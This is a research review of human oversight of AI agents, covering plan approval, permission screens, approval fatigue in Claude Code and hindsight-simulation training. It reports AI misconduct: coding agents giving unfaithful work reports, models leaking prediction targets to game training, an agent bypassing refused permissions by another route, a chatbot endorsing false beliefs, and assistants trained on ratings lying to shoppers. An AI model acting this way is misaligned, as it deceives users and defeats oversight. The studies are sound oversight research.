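Expert reviewers in an earlier study preferred research ideas from an AI agent to ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, to find out whether the AI ideas also worked better. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). All the ideas were ways of prompting language models, for instance to make them less biased or better at maths.

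The researchers chose their preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it. Twenty-four got an AI idea and 19 got a human one. They had three months to write code, run experiments and describe the results in a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on this. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. A new panel of 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects.

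| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (expected, then actual) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ideas. The difference between these drops, 1.83 points, is too large to put down to chance. But the final scores differ by only 0.66 points, which could easily be chance with 43 projects. The difference between the drops is larger because it also includes the lead that the AI ideas had at the start:

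1.17 (AI lead before) + 0.66 (human lead after) = 1.83.

The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse than the human ones. The final difference becomes statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately. However, every project had four or five reviewers, so one disappointing project produces several low scores, which are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

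Ideas that scored well beforehand hardly tended to score well afterward. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. This weakens Si and colleagues' suggestion that the result for the drops is clearer because they compared each idea with itself. Doing so removes differences in quality between ideas, but that helps only if the scores before and after are positively correlated. For the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was −0.32, so proposals that sounded more exciting tended to become less exciting projects, though with 24 ideas this may be chance. Unlike people predicting their own feelings, these reviewers could not reliably predict even how the ideas would rank afterward.

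Experts may be bad at predicting which research will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked 25 experts which of two ideas would do better. On ideas about language processing, they were right 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance. A language model trained on the results of past research, with access to related papers, was right 64.4 percent of the time. Models without this training did no better than guessing. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models trained for this task can match or beat the leading ones, but it did not establish how much their forecasts help people choose ideas.

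Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers tended to assume that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also criticized missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

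This could explain why scores fell in general, but not why they fell further for AI ideas. Perhaps the agent was better at writing an appealing proposal than at finding a method that worked. Some of its proposals were misleading. One relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The use of native speakers was a major reason reviewers were excited about at least one of these six. But leaving out the six ideas did not change the result, so most of the gap probably comes from wrong forecasts about the methods themselves.

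### Letting a program try the ideas

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested three models from 2025, all newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A program, instead of human researchers, turned the models' ideas into code and ran the experiments. One task was to improve a method for training a small language model to solve maths problems. The existing method reached 48.0 percent accuracy. Over ten rounds, each model proposed 500 ideas, and many of the later ones built on ideas that had already worked. The ideas that changed the method itself, and not just its settings, reached 44.5 to 46.5 percent on average, depending on the model. The models had proposed every one of these ideas as an improvement, but nobody had rated them beforehand, so the study doesn't measure how wrong an overseer would have been.

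The best idea reached 69.4 percent, slightly more than the best student's result in a Stanford course that set the same task. This figure is probably a little too high because of the optimizer's curse. If plans are this easy to try, developers can run hundreds and keep the few that work, so being able to identify those plans in advance matters much less.

Trying every idea has its own problems. In a second task, the models several times proposed changes that let the system being trained see the text it was supposed to predict, until the researchers blocked this. When the researchers used the results to train a model to have better ideas, its average idea improved but its best did not. It had learned to repeat two safe suggestions, which made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end. Above all, trying everything is only an option when failure is harmless, so an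 overseer couldn't use this approach with an agent that makes bank transfers.

### Everyday plans, good and bad

A plan for booking a flight might be easier to judge than a research proposal. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six everyday tasks with an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model. For each task, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan beforehand, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both and the rest could do neither. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

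Three of the six plans were flawed. The plan for exchanging currency, for example, put two transactions into a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so one of the transactions never happened.

He and colleagues counted a judgment as correct if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the task and the group, people were correct in 75 to 97 percent of judgments on the sound plans, but in only 3 to 27 percent on the flawed ones. They scored well on the sound plans because they trusted most plans of either kind. Among those who could not edit the plans, an average of about 87 percent trusted each sound plan and about 87 percent trusted each flawed one, so their trust was no evidence that a plan was sound.

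The table shows the share of people in the group that could change nothing who trusted each plan, followed by how often the task ended correctly in three of the groups.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result: no involvement | Correct result: could edit the plan | Correct result: could correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% |
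| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% |
| Setting alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% |
| Booking flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% |

The credit card payment usually went through despite gaps in the plan, presumably because the assistant made up for them, so most people who trusted that plan were right about the outcome. Most people who trusted the plan for the trip were wrong, even though the plan had no flaws, because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request while carrying it out. Even a perfect check of the plan beforehand would not have caught this problem.

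Editing slightly lowered the plans' average quality, from 3.8 out of 5 to 3.6 or 3.7. This is partly because the three sound plans already had full marks, so editing could only lower their scores. But of the three flawed plans, editing significantly improved only the one for exchanging currency, and it made the one for the TV repair worse. The plans had to follow a strict format that participants had just learned in a tutorial, which probably made editing harder.

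The chance to correct actions made a significant difference only for the trip, where the error arose during execution. It raised the share of correct results from 6 to 23 percent, but most people who saw the wrong itinerary and could change it still let it through.

The stakes were low, since participants risked none of their own money and earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. The assistant also had no incentive to oversell its plans, unlike a chatbot rewarded for shoppers' immediate ratings. The flawed plans accurately described what it was going to try, but participants did not foresee that the approach would fail.

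### Showing the consequences of a single action

An accurate description of a single action can still omit information the user needs to decide whether to approve it. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Later, the agent asks for permission to send the auditor report.csv, which it has filled with the full invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains more than the totals. Similarly, Davidov could not tell that permission to delete temporary files would lead to the loss of his photos.

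*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens. Eighty volunteers each used one of the screens to decide on 12 fictional requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
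| Exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen begins with the user's instructions, word for word. Below them are the agent's earlier actions and the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons is a statement that the attachment was built from the raw invoices and that approval would send it to the auditor. The log entries that support this statement are highlighted so the user can check them. The user must judge whether the request is a violation, because the screen doesn't label it as one.

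Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Replacing the full log with the statement of consequences only rearranged that information, and the benefit is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the change reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers did not register the analysis in advance. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

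In this experiment the statements were always correct. In practice, a program would have to work out the consequences. The one that Hossain and colleagues built recognized 107 of 120 unsafe requests in a separate test. Nobody has yet tested whether users would notice a wrong statement. Better presentation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new screen showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their answers, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

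Half of the requests in the approval study were unsafe, a far higher share than most users would ever see. If only 100 requests in 10,000 were unsafe, and people responded to each kind as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the statement of consequences would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals. People would also refuse about 580 more harmless requests. That tradeoff is well worth making if a refusal takes a minute and an unsafe approval means losing 15 years of photos, but not if the worst outcome is a badly named folder. The real numbers would probably be less favourable, because people who almost never see an unsafe request tend to stop reading the screen.

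### Agents that depart from the plan

Developers who use coding agents put much of their effort into the plan. Those in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) say that agreeing on a design first saves them from reviewing and repairing code later. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers often treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) are warier and keep the plan in front of the agent throughout, because they don't rely on it to retain the original instructions.

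Developers have reason to be wary of an agent's plan, because agents often don't follow the plans they write. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models write plans and then act on them one step at a time. A program checked whether each agent carried out the steps of its plan in order, allowing other actions in between. Depending on the model, agents did so in 22 to 27 percent of attempts at simulated household tasks, 12 to 25 percent of attempts to fix software bugs, and 28 to 68 percent of attempts on two sets of web tasks.

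Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. On the household tasks, they kept to 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These figures are rough because it is often debatable whether an action carries out a step. The program's results agreed only modestly with those of two human checkers, whose results agreed no better with each other.

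One remedy is software that forces the agent to follow its plan. With the best version, one model's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48 to 92 percent, but this version also let the agent try several plans and keep the most promising attempt, so following the plan more closely was not the only difference.

Oota and colleagues also had an AI model rate the plans for the household tasks, as an automated overseer might. Its ratings barely predicted which tasks would succeed, with correlations no higher than 0.18. Most types of plan averaged more than 2.5 out of 3, so the model seems to have rated nearly every plan highly, much like the people who trusted 87 percent of everyday plans.

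Departing from a plan is sometimes reasonable. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 attempts by agents to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, repair the code and then test the repair. Three of the four models tended to skip the reproduction test. GPT-5 mini did so mainly on easy bugs, where the test was least needed. When the plan placed the repair before reproducing the bug, another model, Devstral-small, often reproduced the bug first anyway, which is usually the better order.

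For two of the four models, successful attempts followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones, while the other two showed no clear difference. Agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan, because the plan had led them to write a faulty test and then waste effort trying to pass it. Still, reminding agents of the plan every five steps made all four models more successful, so they probably departed from it in some cases only because they forgot it. These plans were part of the agents' standard instructions, and no user had approved them. Agents might treat a plan differently if they had just discussed it with a user.

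When a user approves an AI agent's plan to repair a program, she may also be agreeing to limits that don't show in the result, such as which files the agent can open. If she is happy with the program, she may never care how the agent repaired it. But an agent with a good reason to exceed those limits should still ask her again, even if she would probably be pleased with the outcome.

A person may also be pleased with an outcome because she hasn't noticed what went wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily found defects that made an automatic check fail, but when the code passed the checks, they often missed the defect and remained confident in the work.

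The agent's own account may not help people judge the outcome. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) started from cases in which agents admitted, after a user challenged them, that something they had reported was untrue or unsupported. One agent reported that it had fixed the way a program set up its database, but the code it wrote threw away every command meant for the database. Someone who endorses work like this after reading the report has judged another description of it rather than the outcome.

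### The plans people refuse

All these experiments can show that people approve AI plans they shouldn't, but none tests whether people refuse plans they would later endorse. The approval study comes closest, since people who saw the statement of consequences refused 17 of the 120 harmless requests. But the requests were fictional, so participants couldn't find out whether they would have endorsed the results.

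In He and colleagues' study of everyday tasks, people could say they distrusted a plan but could not stop it, and they later reported whether they trusted the result. Comparing each person's two answers would show how often people who distrusted a plan later trusted its result, but He and colleagues treat the two judgments separately in their main analyses.

In the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, researchers carried out ideas regardless of how reviewers had rated them. Within each group of ideas, the overall ratings beforehand hardly predicted the ratings afterward, so a funder who refused the lower-rated half would have turned down roughly the same share of the good ideas as of the bad ones. This is only a hint about approval, because the reviewers gave scores without being asked to refuse anything, and a different panel judged the results.

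A direct test would be fairly easy for any plan that can run on a copy of the user's files. The researcher would ask the user whether she approves the plan, run it on the copy whatever she answers, and then let her choose between the copy and the original. Status quo bias would favour the original, so if she refused the plan but then chose the copy, that would be good evidence that she was wrong to refuse.

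## What users of deployed AI systems approve and later regret

Companies that run AI products hold records of millions of approvals that users gave, at home and at work, to actions with real consequences. These records usually end before the user learns the outcome, so they are much better evidence of what people approve than of what they regret.

### Risky conversations that users liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could lead people to act in ways they would regret. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The chatbot might confirm a user's false belief, for instance that the government is spying on her. The user might also let it judge right and wrong for her, perhaps by asking whether she is a good person, or let it make a personal decision, such as what to write to her partner.

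The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95 percent were within one level. This is a lenient test, because with only four levels, random ratings would pass at least half the time.

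Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed about 560,000 other conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80 percent of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three risks, the thumbs-up share was higher among conversations where the risk was moderate or severe.

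If developers trained a chatbot on such ratings, it might learn to take these risks more often. As a partial test, the researchers invented 360 conversations that invited a risky answer and had Claude write 32 answers to each. They then picked the best answers using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not much change the share of risky answers.

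In one of these conversations, a tired user has a report due, has not eaten, and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer orders her to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives much the same advice but ends by asking what sounds doable. The study counted only the first answer as risky, and the reward model scored it higher. But the user might well be glad the next day that she followed it. The high ratings are therefore evidence that users like firm guidance and agreement, but only weak evidence that they will regret following it. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

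### Users who reported what happened next

A few users acted on a conversation with Claude and then described the result in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues summarize two groups of about 50 such cases each. In the first, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to partners, relatives or romantic interests. Many regretted it immediately, with remarks like "it wasn't me", and some ended up in a worse quarrel or were blocked. In the second group, people came to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, such as a secret surveillance campaign against them. Some sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or lost money. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

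Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief, but far fewer to those in which they had taken an action they regretted.

Someone who sends a clumsy message soon finds out from the reply, but a person who believes in a hidden plot can treat almost any bad result as further proof of it. These users lacked the facts they needed to judge the outcome, so they were not just rationalizing one they understood. Their continued approval is no evidence that acting on the conversation was a good idea.

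However, the way the researchers selected the cases exaggerates the contrast. They instructed the model that searched for regretted actions to count one only if the user expressed regret and linked it to the AI's influence. Users who sent a drafted message and were delighted by the reply would not have counted, so the cases can't show how often people regret sending such messages. The believers counted whether or not they were content, so it is more informative that most of them were.

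Regretted actions appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, about one in 5,600, and false beliefs that users had adopted appeared in 0.048 percent, about one in 2,100. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot, and if she does so in a new conversation, the study treats it as unrelated to the first. But classification errors could also make the figures too high. If the model wrongly found a regretted action in just one conversation in 10,000, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.018 percent.

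A single transcript also can't show whether a user who said nothing more ever sent the message, or how she felt about it a month later. It can't show what she would have written without help either, and that might have gone just as badly.

### A randomized trial of personal advice

Sharma and colleagues' study was observational, while *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each participant talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 percent of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

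By then, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent had. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

These figures are self-reported, and "following advice" can mean very little. Even in the control group, where people only talked about hobbies, 59.5 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. People also don't accept everything an AI system tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice less often when the system justified it badly.

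Luettgau and colleagues found that receiving personal advice from a chatbot temporarily lowered people's well-being, but following advice about a real problem apparently left them no better or worse off in the long run, on average, than the control group, who chatted about hobbies. This doesn't show that people regretted following the advice, since someone who saw a doctor at the chatbot's suggestion might be very glad she did without being any happier that month. The average can also hide large gains and losses for individual people.

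The trial randomly assigned conversation topics but not whether people followed the advice, so comparing those who followed it with those who didn't would raise the selection problem that Levitt avoided by using coin tosses. The trial also provides little evidence about bad advice, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one such reply.

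### How developers supervise coding agents

Developers often see the result of an agent's work within minutes, so they should be in a good position to compare it with what they approved. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterward. They rarely watched it work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

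How thoroughly the developers reviewed the agent's work depended on what it was for. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests or skimming the agent's summary of its changes. When the work was unfamiliar, they often had to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

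Some users treated the approved plan as a reliable record of what the agent had done, so their later endorsement largely repeated their earlier approval, including any mistakes in it.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider access to the computer. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they read nothing, checked that the program ran and released it.

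A few interviewees described approvals that turned out badly. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another found that agents with full permission created extra files and edited a project's introductory document. In both cases the agent stayed within its permissions but did more than the user wanted. A third refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. This user could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. An agent may respond to a refused command by pursuing the same end with a different one, so a record of refusals doesn't show which plans the user prevented.

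### Judgment or fatigue?

Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

A high acceptance rate does not prove fatigue, because most requests are harmless. Suppose two users each receive 100 requests, three of which would do damage. One user reads them all and refuses those three, while the other reads none and refuses three at random. Both accept 97 percent of requests, but only the first user has judged them. To tell the two apart, a provider would have to check whether users refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. If fatigue is the problem, users should also refuse a smaller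 share of the harmful requests as a session goes on.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of whole plans and 3 percent of single requests. Part of the difference may arise because a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers is more direct evidence of fatigue. The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain that fall, but not why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands near the start.

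Many users avoid permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents admitted becoming less careful about permissions over time. The researchers conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since those approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline. An automated reviewer can also misjudge what a user has agreed to. Anthropic found that when the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode let a dangerous one through, it had usually recognized the danger but mistaken something earlier in the session for the user's consent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that careless approvals could enter training data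 and reinforce the behaviour that users failed to check.

The closest published figure to a rate of regrettable approvals comes from real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. A model judged the harm, and the figures don't include the users' own judgments. Flagged sessions are also unusual, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who approve actions manually. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

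### What a provider would need to record

These studies show that some users regret what they approved, but not how many. None reports what share of approvals people would repeat knowing the outcome. There is even less evidence about requests that users refused.

One part of a benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made alone. In one example, the agent's cleanup deleted data that the user wanted to keep. Complaints like these link a decision to a later judgment of it, which ratings and acceptance rates do not. But they leave out users who were pleased, users who never noticed the problem and users who discovered it after the session ended, so they can't show how often users regret an agent's decisions.

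To measure later endorsement, a provider would need to record what the user saw when she approved a request, how long she looked at it and how many requests she had already answered. It would also need to record what the agent then did, including anything she had not asked for. Some weeks later, it could show her the result and ask whether she was glad of it, and whether she would approve the same request again given only what she knew at the time. The second question helps separate bad decisions from bad luck. The provider would also need an independent check of some of the results, because users like those who believed in secret surveillance would say they were satisfied. For refused requests, it would need to run the test described earlier on a copy of the user's files.

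A simple random sample would find too few regrets. If one conversation in 5,600 led to a regretted action, a survey of 10,000 conversations would find about two on average. The provider could instead survey a large share of the conversations that looked risky and a small share of the rest, then give each answer a weight equal to the number of conversations it represents.

Privacy is a harder obstacle. Privacy rules prevented Sharma and colleagues from following users from one conversation to the next. To learn what people regret, a provider would have to link their records over several weeks. This requires their consent, and people who consent may differ from those who refuse.

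## Training AI on judgments made after the outcome is shown

A provider that trains an assistant on users' later judgments may have to wait weeks before users can say whether they are glad of what they approved. Liang and colleagues shorten the wait by simulating the outcome and showing it to the rater before asking for a rating, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). RLHS makes assistants less likely to mislead people about facts that the outcome will reveal, but it offers less protection against an assistant that changes what people want.

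### Showing the outcome before asking for the rating

The method changes when the rating happens and leaves the rest of RLHF much as it was:

1. A user tells the assistant what she needs and asks about her options.
2. She makes a decision, such as which television to buy, or whether to buy one at all.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts the consequences of actions, simulates what happens next. It might report that the television lacks a feature she needed.
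4. She rates the assistant, or a model standing in for her does.
5. Developers use the ratings to train the assistant.

Liang and colleagues explain the benefit by distinguishing two values. In simplified notation, *s* is a possible state of the world, such as one where the television has the feature, and *U*(*s*) is how well the user's decision would turn out in that state.

The foresight value is how well she expects things to go once the conversation is over:

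foresight value = sum over all *s* of *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*),

where *b*(*s*) is the probability that she herself gives to *s*.

The hindsight value is how well the world model predicts that things will go:

hindsight value = sum over all *s* of *p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the world model's probability for *s*.

The assistant can change *b*(*s*) by telling her something false, so it can raise the foresight value without helping her. It can't change *p*(*s*) this way, as long as developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. To raise the hindsight value, it has to influence what she does.

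### The television that lacked 8K

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two did, while the assistant trained with hindsight told the shopper that none did.

Liang and colleagues score the customer's decision as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
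- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a product that does meet it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The best buy therefore scores 1.

Suppose the false answer leaves the shopper 90 percent sure that she has found the cheapest suitable television, and she sees a 10 percent chance that it is unsuitable. Her foresight value is

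0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

After the honest answer, she buys nothing and expects 0. If she rates the assistant by how well she expects her decision to turn out, she rates the lie higher. Once she knows the outcome, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0, so the honest answer rates higher.

In another example, two 8K televisions cost $1,860 and $1,438, and a third costs $1,010 but has no resolution listed. If the third lacks 8K, buying the $1,438 set scores 1 and buying the $1,860 set scores 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77. The assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings recommended the $1,438 set.

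### Training on simulated customers

The assistants were small Llama models from Meta. A larger Llama model served as both the customer and the world model, so no people took part in the training. The simulated customer consulted chatbots at two stores and chose the one with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for training in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

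The table shows results for one assistant in the shopping setting, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| How the assistant was trained | Average rating | Average score of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, larger model as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, the assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but usually made bad decisions. Training on hindsight ratings helped even when the small, less accurate world model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's mistakes don't reward deception because they don't depend on what the assistant tells the user.

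The mistakes can still do harm. If a world model overrates extended warranties, an assistant can earn better ratings by steering customers toward them. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, because training favours whatever decisions the world model overrates.

Training on shopping tasks also affected one assistant's performance on other tasks. On tests of whether it avoided making up information, its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the assistant learned something from hindsight training that applies beyond shopping.

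### A test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people recruited online, 100 for each assistant. Each participant saw three products and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, and read answers the assistant had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

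| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants. But the difference in regret is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. This is unusually direct evidence that training on prior approval can produce plans that people approve and then regret, and that training on later judgments can reduce the regret.

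But this was an easy test for hindsight, because the outcome was a single fact about a product that participants could learn in seconds. They had not chosen the requirement, spent their own money or lived with the television. Advice to leave a job has no such simple outcome, and simulating it would require predicting feelings that people themselves often mispredict.

People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. If the assistant had wrongly talked someone out of buying a suitable television, she would have had no reason to lower the assistant's rating. Hindsight about the chosen option reveals bad purchases but not good ones that were missed, so this kind of training could still leave an assistant too quick to discourage buying.

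The same gap allows an assistant to hide better options. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, which scores 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81. She would learn that the racks were adjustable but not that she had overpaid. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gives the rater full information about the outcome, which is easy in a simulated shop but much harder when nobody knows what the alternatives would have led to.

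### How well simulations stand in for people

To check the simulated customer, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The model's choice of store matched the majority's in all ten. This suggests a high rate of agreement, but ten scenarios are too few to estimate it precisely. If the true rate were only 75 percent, ten matches would still happen about 6 percent of the time. A majority vote also hides disagreement between individuals, which would matter for advice about a marriage, though it hardly matters when the question is whether a television has 8K.

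The simulation must also cover enough time. A shopper knows about her television's resolution within a day, but someone who retrains as a nurse may need years to find out whether it was a good idea. Liang and colleagues prove that, if later benefits count for less, the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. Suppose an outcome can be worth between 0 and 1 each month, and each month counts for 10 percent less than the one before, so the greatest possible total is 10. Stopping after 12 months could misjudge the difference between two pieces of advice by up to about 2.8, compared with about 0.2 after 36 months.

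Real ratings after a delay would avoid some of these problems. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away and again when they open an email that seems related to the conversation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it was no longer in force.

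The direction fits Liang and colleagues' results, but the evidence is weak. Of the five reported qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. A related email also doesn't show that anyone had acted on the advice. Most of the conversations were about homework, and two days is too soon to judge many kinds of advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so they could not test whether real delayed feedback works as well as simulated hindsight.

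### Changing the person who gives the rating

An assistant rewarded for later endorsement can earn that reward by improving the outcome or by changing the preferences of the person who judges it. Hindsight simulation is not designed to prevent such changes in preference. Liang and colleagues' definitions assume that the user's preferences stay the same, and their participants had a fixed requirement that the assistant could not talk them out of.

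In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled actions that can change both the world and the person's preferences. The same action may therefore get a different reward depending on which version of the person judges it.

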